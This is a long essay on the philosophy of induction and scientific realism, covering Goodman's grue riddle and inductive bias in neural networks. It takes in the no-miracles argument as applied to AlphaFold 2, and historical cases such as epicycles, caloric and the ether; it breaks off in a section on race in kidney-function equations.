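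Suppose two sensible learning programs receive three observations, in which *y* is 1 when *x* is 0, 2 when *x* is 1, and 4 when *x* is 2. One program fits curves of the form *y* = *a* · *b*ˣ and finds *y* = 2ˣ. The other fits curves of the form *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*² and finds *y* = 1 + *x*/2 + *x*²/2. Both curves fit the data perfectly.

| *x* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
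| Exponential curve | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Quadratic curve | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 56 |

The exponential curve is right if *y* is the number of cells in a dish where every cell divides once an hour, while the quadratic is right for every *x* if *y* is the largest number of pieces that *x* straight cuts can make from a pancake. A fourth observation would distinguish the two curves, but infinitely many other curves would fit all four.

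Both programs choose the curve that fits best, and differ only in the family of curves they were given. Sterkenburg and Grünwald view many standard learning methods as procedures that likewise take a set of candidate models as well as data. Mathematicians can prove that such a procedure makes good use of its candidates, but the proof doesn't show whether those candidates suit cells or pancakes.

Researchers usually check a model on data held back from training, but this does not remove the need for a bias. Wolpert argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that preferring such checks itself corresponds to a bias towards some targets over others. In Goodman's example, the held-back emeralds would all come from before 2030, so "green" and "grue" would both pass.

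Buckner finds a version of Goodman's riddle in image classifiers. These networks rely partly on features that people cannot make sense of, and slight changes to those features can make a network mislabel a picture. Yet the features help a network classify new photographs, even though no human language has a word for them. Anyone who dismisses them as unnatural is relying on human standards of similarity, which Goodman asked people to justify.

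### Does simplicity settle the matter?

Many computer scientists answer that the world is structured rather than randomly labelled. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum et al., 2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks fit it well. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), induction provably works if environments are generally structured and learners choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, "all emeralds are green" looks simpler than "all emeralds are green if observed before 2030 and otherwise blue".

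"All emeralds are green" looks simpler in English, but in the language of grue and bleen, "all emeralds are grue" is the shorter sentence. Even in plain logic, the choice of language can greatly affect length. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, describe a calculation covering all 65,536 categories that can be defined with four yes-or-no features. In a language with nine logical operators, no category needs more than 8 symbols. If the only operator is "not both", some need 16, and if the only operators are "or" and "not", some need 35.

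The standard way to limit this dependence is Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program length that Suñé and Martínez used to compare patterns. Write *K*ᵤ(*x*) for the complexity of *x*, in bits, when the programs are in the language *U*. For any two general-purpose languages *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

|*K*ᵤ(*x*) − *K*ᵥ(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

This holds because putting a translator in front of any program in *U* turns it into a program in *V*, and the translator's length doesn't depend on *x*. A translator of 1,000 bits adds little to the length of a billion-bit description.

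The choice of language can matter a great deal for short descriptions. Suppose a hypothesis takes 100 bits in *U* and its rival takes 150. If *c* is 1,000, the lengths could be reversed in *V*. Under a common convention, each extra bit halves the probability a learner assigns to a hypothesis before seeing any data. A gap of 50 bits then means odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1, and the language determines which hypothesis those odds favour.

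More data normally corrects a poor initial choice between hypotheses because one of them begins to make worse predictions, but the green and grue hypotheses predict the same observations until 2030. Picking out one day in a century takes about 15 bits, so "all emeralds are grue" takes about 15 more bits to state in English than "all emeralds are green", and the reverse is true in a language where "grue" is a basic word. Examining more emeralds before 2030 won't change either difference. *Law without law* (2017) discusses a similar property that flips once an observer's record passes a very large length, and resolves the puzzle by noting that its guarantee about future observations holds only when the record is long enough. This is correct, but it doesn't help someone who has to make a prediction now.

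Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, remarks that people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. The wrong predictions would come only after 2030, but Scorzato (2025, later revised) proposes that the clumsiness already shows up in measurement.

Scorzato begins with an extreme version of the riddle, in which a single symbol Ξ is defined to contain an entire theory, so that the theory can be written as "Ξ = 0". Any theory can be made as short as one likes in this way if every language is allowed. He therefore allows only languages whose basic terms stand for things people can measure directly, and he requires a direct measurement to give one value with one connected range of error. A thermometer may read 20 ± 1 degrees, but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Suppose someone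 with a slightly inaccurate clock first sees an emerald around midnight on the critical date. They can tell that it is green, but in the language of grue and bleen their result is "either grue or bleen", which is two separate ranges. So grue can be measured only indirectly, with a colour meter and a clock.

Scorzato defines the complexity of a theory as the length of its assumptions in the shortest formulation that is logically equivalent and keeps every measurement equally precise. "All emeralds are grue" is longer than "All emeralds are green" because it needs an extra definition. He applies the same reasoning to the joke that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. A believer has to assume that people seldom lie, except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld. The believer could shorten this by inventing a word for everybody else, but would have to find out which respondents to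 every survey ever taken had lived there.

This improves on comparing sentence lengths, because a measuring instrument is harder to invent than a word. But it does not fully escape Goodman's symmetry. If somebody had an instrument that responded directly to grue, its readings near midnight would be split when translated into green and blue. We favour "green" because eyes and colour meters respond to light and not to the date, which people know from observations made before 2030. Scorzato does not claim otherwise. He aims to describe which theories scientists accept, and he says nobody should expect a proof that those theories will keep making correct predictions.

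### Experiments on what networks learn easily

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik suggest considering how easy a concept is to learn instead of how long its description is. Their main examples are quantifiers, such as "some" and "most". Linguists have argued that the simple quantifiers of human languages are all monotone. "At least 4" is monotone because if at least 4 students cycled to class, at least 4 came to class. "At least 6 or at most 2" is not monotone, because it could be true of the students who cycled and false of the students who came.

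In a 2019 experiment, the two researchers trained networks to judge whether a made-up quantifier was true of a situation. The networks learned all the meanings, but they learned the monotone ones reliably faster. A larger study in 2025 found the same tendency across a wide range of quantifiers. The order of difficulty was also largely the same for two quite different kinds of network: LSTMs, which read a sequence step by step and keep a running memory, and transformers, which compare the items directly.

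In October 2026, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik proposed that this order is the same for all sufficiently general learners, up to something like the constant *c* in Kolmogorov complexity. They accept that the no-free-lunch theorem makes this false for arbitrary sets of meanings, so they restrict the claim to "sufficiently natural" ones. Since they have not yet determined which sets qualify, their proposal does not explain what is wrong with "grue". LSTMs and transformers may also share biases that other learners lack. A concept that is easy to learn is not necessarily more real than a difficult one. Whether a room contains at least 6 or at most 2 people is as definite a fact as whether it contains at least 4.

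A network can also learn its examples perfectly without learning the pattern a person would see in them. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, studied a pattern that young children pick up: things with the same name tend to have the same shape. This is an overhypothesis, a generalisation about generalisations, which lets a child extend a new noun after very few examples. Cacioli trained small transformers on made-up sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". All blickets had the shape "mundi", while their colours and textures varied, and the other 31 nouns followed the same pattern. When choosing between a noun's shape and a wrong one, the models were right every time for nouns from their training but only 50 to 52% of the time for new nouns, which is no better than guessing.

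That comparison is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because they had seen no example of the new nouns. Even a child who knew that shape matters could not have guessed which shape a "zull" has. In a fairer test, Cacioli first showed the models one sentence about a zull. The correct shape's average rank in their predictions then improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models had become more likely to repeat the shape word without connecting it to the zull. They also had trouble telling new nouns apart, since training had never adjusted the numbers that represent those words.

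In another version of the experiment, some nouns had a constant texture instead of a constant shape. The models scored 98 to 100% on these nouns when the question used a familiar sentence pattern, but only 14 to 24% when it gave the noun alone. They had apparently learned which sort of word goes in which place in a sentence. Cacioli's sentences were so rigid that this was a reliable regularity, and an easier one to exploit for a model that only has to predict the next word. The models had at most 25.6 million weights, so these results are weak evidence about large language models.

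### What a match between bias and environment is evidence for

Whenever a concept carries over to new cases, the learner's bias has matched its environment. That match depends on the environment as much as on the learner, though some people take it as a reason to doubt that the concept tracks anything real. The program that fits quadratic curves needed the right bias to predict 56 pieces of pancake after ten cuts, but 56 is correct because of how straight lines cross, whether or not anyone had written the program.

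Successful projection is therefore evidence of a regularity in the world. Its strength depends on which rival concepts the new cases could have ruled out. A single green emerald first seen in 2031 would refute "all emeralds are grue", which no number of green emeralds found before 2030 could do. The rivals that arise in practice, such as the snow behind the huskies, are usually less contrived, and a few well-chosen new cases can rule them out.

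It is hard to show that a concept names the property responsible for its predictive success. Suppose "grue" means green if first examined before some future date, and blue otherwise. Someone who has always called emeralds grue has never made a wrong prediction about them, but only because emeralds are green.

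## Is accuracy about the world the best explanation of a model's predictive success?

Scientific realists think that cases like "grue" are rare, and that a theory that keeps making correct predictions usually does so because it is at least roughly right about the world. J. J. C. Smart, in a passage quoted in *Realism, Miracles, and the Common Cause* (2022), wrote that anyone who denies this about electrons has to believe in "a cosmic coincidence", in which countless observations turn out, for no reason, just as they would if electrons existed. This reasoning is called the no-miracles argument, after Hilary Putnam's 1975 remark that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle".

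In *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, Musgrave treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. People reason this way when they hear scratching in the wall, find that cheese has disappeared and conclude that they have a mouse. The conclusion could be false, but it is reasonable to believe. Musgrave thinks the rival explanations of a theory's success are mostly circular. For example, saying that everything observable happens as if the theory were true only repeats that its predictions are correct.

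A model's success in fitting the data used to build it needs no further explanation. Musgrave imagines a scientist who guesses that one quantity, *P*, depends linearly on another, *Q*. She finds that *P* is 3 when *Q* is 0 and 10 when *Q* is 1, so she draws the line *P* = 7*Q* + 3. The line fits both measurements only because she used them to draw it. It would be more impressive if *P* turned out to be 38 when *Q* is 5. A network's accuracy on its training data is like the fit to the first two points, so the argument has to start from its accuracy on new cases.

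A theory can also succeed because part of it is true. Ptolemy placed a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe, yet he correctly predicted when Mars, Jupiter and Saturn would seem to move backwards. This happens when the Earth overtakes them on its yearly orbit of the Sun. Ptolemy had given each planet an extra circular motion with a period of one year, which had the same effect. Musgrave concludes that Ptolemy succeeded because he was right about how the Earth, the Sun and these planets move relative to one another.

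### The base-rate objection

In 2000, Colin Howson objected that the argument ignores how common true theories are. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, illustrates the mistake with a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A test detects every case but also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. If 1,000 people take it, about one ill person and about 50 healthy people will test positive, so someone who tests positive has only a 2% chance of being ill.

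Let *T* mean that a theory is approximately true and *S* that it predicts successfully. Bayes's theorem gives the probability that a successful theory is true:

P(*T*|*S*) = P(*S*|*T*) P(*T*) / [P(*S*|*T*) P(*T*) + P(*S*|not *T*) P(not *T*)].

Suppose a true theory has a 0.9 chance of success and a false one a 0.1 chance. If the prior probability P(*T*) is 0.01, the result is

0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) ≈ 0.08.

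If the prior is 0.25, the result is

0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075) = 0.75.

Two people can agree that success is nine times as likely for a true theory as for a false one, but disagree about whether a successful theory is probably true because they start with different priors. The realist cannot simply assume the higher prior, since an anti-realist will dispute it. Magnus and Callender, in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, think this is why the general debate about realism seems impossible to resolve. Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, rejected a later attempt to repair the no-miracles argument and saw no realistic hope of reviving it.

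Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann replied in 2018 that a field's record of success puts limits on the prior. Suppose that scientists in one field have tested 1,000 theories and 300 of them succeeded. If *x* of the theories are approximately true, and the chances of success are still 0.9 and 0.1, then

0.9*x* + 0.1(1,000 − *x*) = 300.

This gives *x* = 250, so the prior is 0.25, or (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) in terms of rates. Of the 300 successful theories, 225 are true and 75 are false, so the probability that a successful theory is true is again 0.75. The argument can therefore hold even if most theories in the field fail. If true theories always succeed, a successful theory is more likely true than not once the overall success rate exceeds about twice the rate for false theories.

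Florian Boge doubts that a field's record is much evidence about its next theory. He asks why we should expect a newcomer to do fairly well just because a few weather forecasters in ancient Greece did. Nyström answers that someone who knows nothing else about the newcomer should treat them as a random pick from the group, and that anyone who thinks the newcomer is different has to say why.

Boge also points out that many theories in a field may contradict one another. If they fall into ten incompatible groups, he argues, the prior can be at most 0.1, which conflicts with the 0.25 above. Nyström accepts this reasoning but thinks it casts doubt instead on the assumption that false theories seldom succeed. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 theories are true. The true theories would account for about 90 of the 300 successes, so the other 210 would have to come from the 900 false theories, which would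 then succeed 23% of the time instead of 10%. A successful theory would have only a 30% chance of being true.

Dawid and Hartmann therefore showed that the argument can be valid, but not how often false theories succeed. Critics think this happens often and cite successful theories that scientists later abandoned.

### From theories to trained networks

In 2024, the philosophers Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel asked whether people who accept the no-miracles argument should also apply it to AI systems. Their main example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. At the CASP14 competition in 2020, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the runner-up.

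They discuss three obstacles. One is that a theory can be true or false because it consists of statements, while a network contains only numbers. They answer that truth is a special case of accurate representation. A map can accurately show how long the Nile is without being a statement. Their version of the argument replaces "is approximately true" with "accurately represents its target".

Another obstacle is some philosophers' view that nothing represents anything unless somebody intends it to. Ronald Giere held this view because any two things are alike in some way, and somebody has to specify which similarities matter. Rowbottom and colleagues reply that a model only has to be about its target. According to the leading naturalistic theories of the mind, a brain state can be about something because of its causes, structure or function, without anyone intending it. They think the states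 of a trained network can be about something in the same way. Their reply depends on one of those theories being correct.

The last obstacle is that nobody can point to a theory inside AlphaFold 2. But scientists don't make predictions from a single theory either. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet, Neptune, must be. Besides Newton's laws, he needed estimates of the planets' masses, a model that treated planets as points, various approximations, and the Titius–Bode law, a rule of thumb about the spacing of planets. Rowbottom and colleagues conclude that a successful prediction supports the accuracy of everything that went into it, taken as a whole, and that the same applies to an AI system.

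They claim that the resulting argument is as good as the traditional one, so either both are sound or neither is. An anti-realist could accept this and argue that if it is absurd to conclude that AlphaFold 2 contains accurate representations, there must also be something wrong with the traditional argument about electrons.

Applying the argument to AI also requires estimating how often inaccurate systems succeed, which Rowbottom and colleagues do not attempt. They find it plausible that the rate is low, since a system that systematically misrepresented the geometry of proteins would probably predict their shapes badly. The rate could be high for many other networks. For example, the classifier that recognised huskies by the snow succeeded on photographs like those it was trained on.

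A later talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, raised doubts about whether the 2024 argument was as plausible as the traditional one. In *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), Rowbottom and colleagues defend a weaker version, which concludes only that a successful system contains quasi-representations, things that would count as representations if they were about something. Their example is GraphCast, an AI system that forecasts the weather worldwide. Suppose a pattern of activity in such a system grew stronger and weaker along with a storm over the Atlantic. Philosophers may disagree about whether the pattern is *about* the storm, but either way the match could help explain why the forecasts are good.

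Anti-realists can accept this version because it lets them interpret quasi-representations very weakly. Bas van Fraassen, for example, holds that science aims only to be right about what people can observe. He could say that the pattern matches the observable weather and claim nothing more. Since realists and anti-realists can both accept the conclusion, it cannot settle their disagreement. It would support the claim that a learned concept tracks a regularity in the world, but it would not show that the concept picks out a natural kind.

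### Do successful theories simply survive?

Van Fraassen proposed a different explanation of success in 1980. Nobody should be surprised that mice run from their enemies, he wrote, because species that could not cope with their enemies no longer exist. Scientists likewise discard theories that fail, so the theories they still use are successful ones. The explanation seems to suit neural networks even better, because training changes the weights that lead to errors and engineers abandon networks that do badly in tests.

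Jarrett Leplin replied that this explains why scientists have successful theories, but not why any particular theory succeeds. Similarly, Wimbledon's strict entry requirements explain why the finalists are great players, but not what makes a particular finalist great, which might be her serve or concentration. Rowbottom and colleagues make the same point about AlphaFold 2. Its training explains how its developers came to have a successful system, but an identical system that had come into existence by chance would predict equally well.

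*The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* grants that selection leaves the success of a particular theory unexplained, but denies that this is a problem. Suppose you hire a psychic from an agency and secretly choose a number between 000 and 999. The agency sends you Clara, who names your number. You are impressed until you learn that 100,000 candidates had guessed, and that the agency picked Clara at random from those who were right. About 100 of them would be right by luck. You still can't explain why Clara in particular guessed correctly, but you no longer have a good reason to think she is psychic. In the same way, the success of any one theory may be a coincidence if scientists chose it from a large enough number of theories.

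This works only if there were many successful but false theories to choose from, and if scientists' methods do not strongly favour true ones. *The Coincidentalist Reply* acknowledges that it spells out these commitments without defending them. It also acknowledges that people expect a good theory to keep succeeding, whereas nobody would expect Clara to guess the next number. If all 100 lucky candidates guessed again, there would be a 90% chance that they would all be wrong.

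To check whether a network's success was luck, we can test it on data that nobody used to train or select it. Ordinary test sets do not always qualify, because engineers may try many networks on the same one and keep the best. CASP, which assesses protein structure prediction, is a better test. Teams submit their predictions before the experimental structures are public, so luck is a poor explanation of AlphaFold 2's results there.

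Van Fraassen does not have to rely on luck, however. He described the surviving theories as those that had "latched on to the actual regularities in nature", and a network that had done this would also do well on new data. Its success would not show that it represented whatever causes those regularities. Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, use the term "naked predictions" for numbers that come without any account of what exists. They imagine Newton giving astronomical data to a learning machine. The machine would probably not produce the inverse-square law of gravity. It might instead produce hundreds of pages of numerical relationships that no person could interpret but that it could still use to predict. They ask whether a Martian who was comfortable with those pages would have an interpretable theory of gravity, and leave the question open.

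### Networks as toy models

A network might also represent its target without closely resembling it. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares scientists' networks to toy models, which are extremely simple and leave out most of what happens in the real system. In Thomas Schelling's famous 1971 model, pieces on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and the board ends up segregated. The model leaves out, for instance, the cost of moving house and the effect of institutional racism on where people live. It still supports the true conclusion that a city is susceptible to segregation if its residents have even a weak preference about their neighbours' race.

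Sullivan argues that neural networks, though complex, idealise as heavily as simple models do. One well-known network detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Its developers shrank each photograph to 299 by 299 pixels and converted it into numbers for red, green and blue, so the network's input looks less like a mole than the original photograph did. But a photograph with inverted colours also looks less like its subject, and people can learn just as much from it if they know about the inversion. On this view, a network represents its target if facts about the network can be suitably translated into true claims about the target.

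Those claims may be modest. Without other evidence, the melanoma network might show only that certain differences in pigment *could* be signs of cancer, just as many philosophers think the checkerboard shows only how segregation could arise. If Sullivan is right, a network can be scientifically useful even though many of its assumptions are false.

Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects that people who use networks usually put in the data and read off the prediction without translating anything. A probe may reveal that a network uses information about some feature, but this is mainly a discovery about the network and may not help anyone reason about the target. Kieval makes an exception for networks whose designers built in knowledge of the target, because this gives some reason to think that what the network learns will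 reflect the target's structure. AlphaFold 2 seems to qualify, because its designers built in geometric constraints that any physically possible protein must satisfy, such as the rule that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined.

### What success shows about a single concept

Even if AlphaFold 2 is accurate overall, a particular concept inside it may not be. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, warns that the word "representation" makes it easy to confuse the two, because people use it both for a whole trained network and for a pattern of activity within one. Le Verrier's prediction shows why the difference matters, because it led astronomers to Neptune even though one of its assumptions was wrong. He relied on the Titius–Bode law to assume that the planet was about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus, but it is only about 1.6 times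 as far.

Errors can also cancel out. In Musgrave's example, "dogs are two-legged" and "humans are dogs" together correctly imply that humans are two-legged. Two concepts in a network could be wrong in ways that compensate for each other, and training might leave both in place because it corrects only errors in the final prediction.

To assess a single concept, researchers have to find out what it contributes to the model's predictions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) holds that explaining a computation means finding what makes a difference to it, by asking what would happen if things were different. Kim and colleagues' test of the colour red was an experiment of this kind. If altering a pattern makes predictions for new cases worse, the pattern was useful, and researchers can apply Bayes's theorem to that pattern instead of to the whole network.

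Suppose a pattern in the husky classifier has a 0.25 prior probability of tracking the animals' anatomy, and otherwise tracks only something that tends to appear with them, such as snow. A pattern that tracks anatomy has a 0.9 chance of proving useful. If the new photographs resemble the old ones, a pattern that tracks snow might have a 0.8 chance, so finding that the pattern is useful raises the probability that it tracks anatomy only from 0.25 to 0.27. If the new photographs show huskies indoors, a pattern that tracks snow might have only a 0.1 chance, and the same finding would raise the probability to 0.75.

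## Which successful categories were later judged not to name real kinds?

Scientists have sometimes used a concept successfully for generations and then concluded that it refers to nothing. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) used such cases to attack the no-miracles argument. His dozen examples include phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things give off, and the ether, a medium that physicists thought filled space and carried light. He guessed that among highly successful past theories, those whose central terms we now think refer to nothing outnumber the others by about six to one.

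Laudan also found theories that were right about what exists but predicted badly. Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move had little success for about thirty years, while geologists who assumed that the continents do not move did well until the 1960s.

Philosophers often interpret Laudan's argument, called the pessimistic induction, to mean that our successful theories are probably false because most earlier ones were. That version is weak because Laudan picked his examples and never counted how many successful theories had turned out to be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124 and found that scientists still accepted 72% of them and had abandoned 15%. Ludwig Fahrbach added that the abandoned theories come from the first 5% of all scientific work. Brad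 Wray replied that someone could have defended the theories of 1890 or 1950 in the same way, and would have been wrong.

Success would still be some evidence of truth even if the six-to-one ratio were accurate. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 theories are true and all 20 succeed, while 5% of the 980 false ones also succeed. The 49 successful false theories outnumber the true ones, but a successful theory has a 29% chance of being true, compared with 2% for a theory picked at random.

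Laudan's cases count more heavily against the claim that only truth could explain an impressive prediction. Musgrave answers that the theories on Laudan's list also made predictions that failed. Their success was only partial, so they need only have been partly true, as Ptolemy's theory was. In the 1990s, Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos developed this idea into selective realism, the view that a theory's success supports only the parts that were needed to make its successful predictions. John Worrall had proposed structural realism in 1989. He thought that a theory's mathematical structure survives when the theory is replaced, and that we should believe in this structure but not in the theory's account of what things are made of.

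### Epicycles

In the second century, Ptolemy used two circles to predict the apparent backward motion of Mars, which happens about every 26 months. In his model, Mars travels around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around a larger circle, the deferent, with the Earth near its middle.

The scheme works because the line from the Earth to Mars is the sum of two others, one from the Earth to the Sun and one from the Sun to Mars. Ptolemy's deferent reproduces the motion of Mars around the Sun, and his epicycle reproduces the Earth's. He gave the epicycle a radius of 39.5 units and the deferent a radius of 60. If the circles stand for the two orbits, Mars should be 60 / 39.5 = 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, which matches the actual ratio.

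Ptolemy's tables usually gave a planet's direction to within a degree or two, though Mars could be several degrees off. His distances were much worse. His model brought the Moon almost twice as close at some times as at others, so its apparent width should have nearly doubled. He also kept Venus between the Earth and the Sun, where it could never look full, but in 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that it goes through a complete set of phases. By then Johannes Kepler had given up circles, because the best arrangement he could find for Mars still missed some observations by about a quarter of the Moon's width. Epicycles were also very flexible, since enough of them can trace almost any closed path.

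Selective realists can account for this case, because the successful predictions came from the relative motions, which astronomers kept. Laudan objects that Copernicus discarded another part that contributed to the predictions, the equant. This was a point away from the centre of the deferent, from which the epicycle would seem to move at a steady speed. But Kepler's theory explains why the equant worked. A planet on an ellipse seems to move at an almost steady speed when seen from the focus not occupied by the Sun. Copernicus had discarded a good approximation, so a part's survival in the next theory is an unreliable test of whether it was right.

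### Caloric

Many physicists around 1800 thought heat was a fluid, which they called caloric. They thought its particles repelled one another, which explained why heat spreads and why most things expand when they warm up. Some caloric could also be latent, or hidden, so that it took up room without raising the temperature.

Its most famous success concerns the speed of sound. Isaac Newton had calculated the speed as the square root of the air's pressure divided by its density. At 6°C this gives 282.42 metres per second, but members of the French Academy had measured 337.18. Newton knew his figure was too low. According to Acoustics Today (2009), he raised it from 979 to 1,142 feet per second with a specious correction for the size of air particles.

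Laplace, in *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water* (1816), found the real cause. A sound wave squeezes the air, and squeezed air becomes warmer, which makes it push back harder. The vibrations are too quick for the heat to escape. Laplace thought the warmth was latent caloric that the squeezing had released. He concluded that

speed of sound = Newton's speed × √γ,

where γ is the heat needed to warm some air by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume.

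Nobody had measured γ directly, so Laplace calculated it from an experiment by François Delaroche and Jacques Bérard. They had found that air at 1.36 times normal pressure gave off 1.24 times as much heat on cooling as the same volume at normal pressure. Laplace assumed that the heat in air at a given pressure is proportional to the air's volume. This gave him γ = 0.36 / 0.24 = 1.5 and a speed of sound of about 346 metres per second, which reduced the error from 16% to under 3%.

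But the measurement was wrong. A volume of air at 1.36 times the pressure contains 1.36 times as much air, and gives off very nearly 1.36 times as much heat. With that figure, Laplace's method would have given γ = 0.36 / 0.36 = 1, and so no correction. He assumed that heat is a substance that air contains in a definite amount, and this assumption produced a good number only because of an experimental error. The formula is still in use. With the modern value of γ, 1.40, it gives a speed of sound of 334 metres per second, within about one metre per second of the modern measurement.

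The part of Laplace's theory that survived requires only that compressed air warms up and has no time to cool, not that heat is a fluid. Hasok Chang (2003), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, argues that beliefs about a material caloric were nevertheless central to the theory's successes. They were certainly central to how Laplace thought about the problem, but a belief can lead someone to a correct formula that doesn't depend on it. The nineteenth-century historian William Whewell complained that Laplace's doctrine of heat in gases had no unexpected confirmation and needed many assumptions to explain a few laws.

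Physicists gave up caloric because they found they could make heat. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the boring went on, although a fluid stored in the metal should have run out. Defenders of caloric replied that friction released only a tiny part of the supply. Mendoza (1961) points out in *A sketch for a history of early thermodynamics* that half a century passed before James Joule accurately measured how much heat a given amount of work produces. In the meantime, Brush writes in *The Wave Theory of Heat*, many physicists came to think that heat was a vibration of the ether. The ether, which physicists also later gave up, thus helped to replace caloric.

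In 1824, Sadi Carnot also relied on caloric when he worked out what limits the efficiency of a steam engine. Erlichson (1999), in *Sadi Carnot, ‘Founder of the Second Law of Thermodynamics’*, still credits him with founding the second law of thermodynamics. Carnot was right that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works, though he wrongly believed that all the heat passes through the engine, when some of it turns into work.

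### The luminiferous ether

Augustin Fresnel treated light as a wave in the ether. His theory implied that the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot in the middle, because the centre of the shadow is equally far from every point on the disc's edge, so waves passing the edge would arrive there in step and reinforce one another. In 1819, this seemed absurd to the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, but François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot. Laudan considers this as clear a case of success as any.

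Fresnel also worked out how much light a transparent surface reflects. If light strikes the surface at an angle *i* from the perpendicular and continues inside at an angle *r*, the reflected fraction is

sin²(*i* − *r*) / sin²(*i* + *r*)

for light vibrating parallel to the surface, and

tan²(*i* − *r*) / tan²(*i* + *r*)

for light vibrating at right angles to that. For ordinary glass and an angle of 45°, the two fractions are about 9% and 1%, which is why polarised sunglasses reduce glare.

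The ether had to be as stiff as a solid to carry vibrations of this kind, yet the planets moved through it without slowing down. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether by comparing the speed of light in two directions. The effect was less than a twentieth of what they expected. Albert Einstein's theory of relativity (1905) then explained the behaviour of light without an ether.

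Fresnel's formulas still follow from James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, though the thing that oscillates is now an electromagnetic field. This is Worrall's main example. He took it from Henri Poincaré, who had argued in 1900 that such equations express real relations between things whose nature we cannot know.

"Ether" may instead have referred to the electromagnetic field all along, as Hardin and Rosenberg suggested in *In defense of convergent realism* (1982). Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, warns that dropping a word can hide how much of a theory scientists have kept. But if a word can refer even when most of what people believed about its object is false, we would learn little about the world from knowing that our own words refer.

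### Can anyone identify the working parts in advance?

That last point comes from Kyle Stanford's *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003). His main objection to selective realists is that they rely on hindsight. They credit a theory's success to the parts that later survived, but the scientists who used the theory often chose different parts. Maxwell insisted that energy travelling between two bodies must be in a material medium. Antoine Lavoisier could hardly conceive of heat without a fluid. The biologist August Weismann argued in 1892 that the cells of a body could differ only if each kind received a different share of the hereditary material, but nearly all cells receive the same material. If scientists this able misjudged which parts of their theories were essential, we may be misjudging ours too.

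Psillos replies that one can separate the parts of a theory without knowing what will replace it. Peter Vickers offers a test for doing this, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An assumption does not deserve belief if it contributes to a prediction only by implying a weaker claim that is enough for the prediction. "Light is a vibration of the ether" implies that something in light rises and falls regularly and adds up where beams meet. This weaker claim is enough to predict the bright spot, and Poisson could have substituted it for the ether assumption in 1819.

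The test answers part of the objection. Maxwell and Lavoisier were reporting what they could imagine, not checking which premises a calculation uses. But Stanford is right that brilliant scientists failed to distinguish the two, and a realist today has to do so for theories that seem just as inescapable. The test also leads people to believe less and less, and Vickers himself worries that one could keep weakening the assumptions until only the mathematics is left.

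Believing only the mathematics also has problems. In 1928 Max Newman showed that a claim about pure structure is almost empty, because if there are enough things in the world, some set of relations among them will always have the required structure. Stanford adds that an equation can survive without describing anything fundamental. For example, Francis Galton held that each parent contributes a quarter of a person's inheritance, each grandparent a sixteenth, and so on. Geneticists can still recover his series as an average for some traits in a population, but it does not describe how genes pass from parent to child.

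### Race in kidney-function equations

A statistical category can also predict well without naming the cause of what it predicts. Healthy kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product of muscle, out of the blood. Doctors measure its concentration and use an equation to estimate the filtration rate, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. The 2009 equation of the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) was

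141 × min(*C*/*k*, 1)ᵃ × max(*C*/*k*, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black),

where *C* is the creatinine level, and *k* and *a* are constants that differ between women and men. Two patients of the same age and sex with identical blood tests could therefore have estimates of 60 and 69.5.

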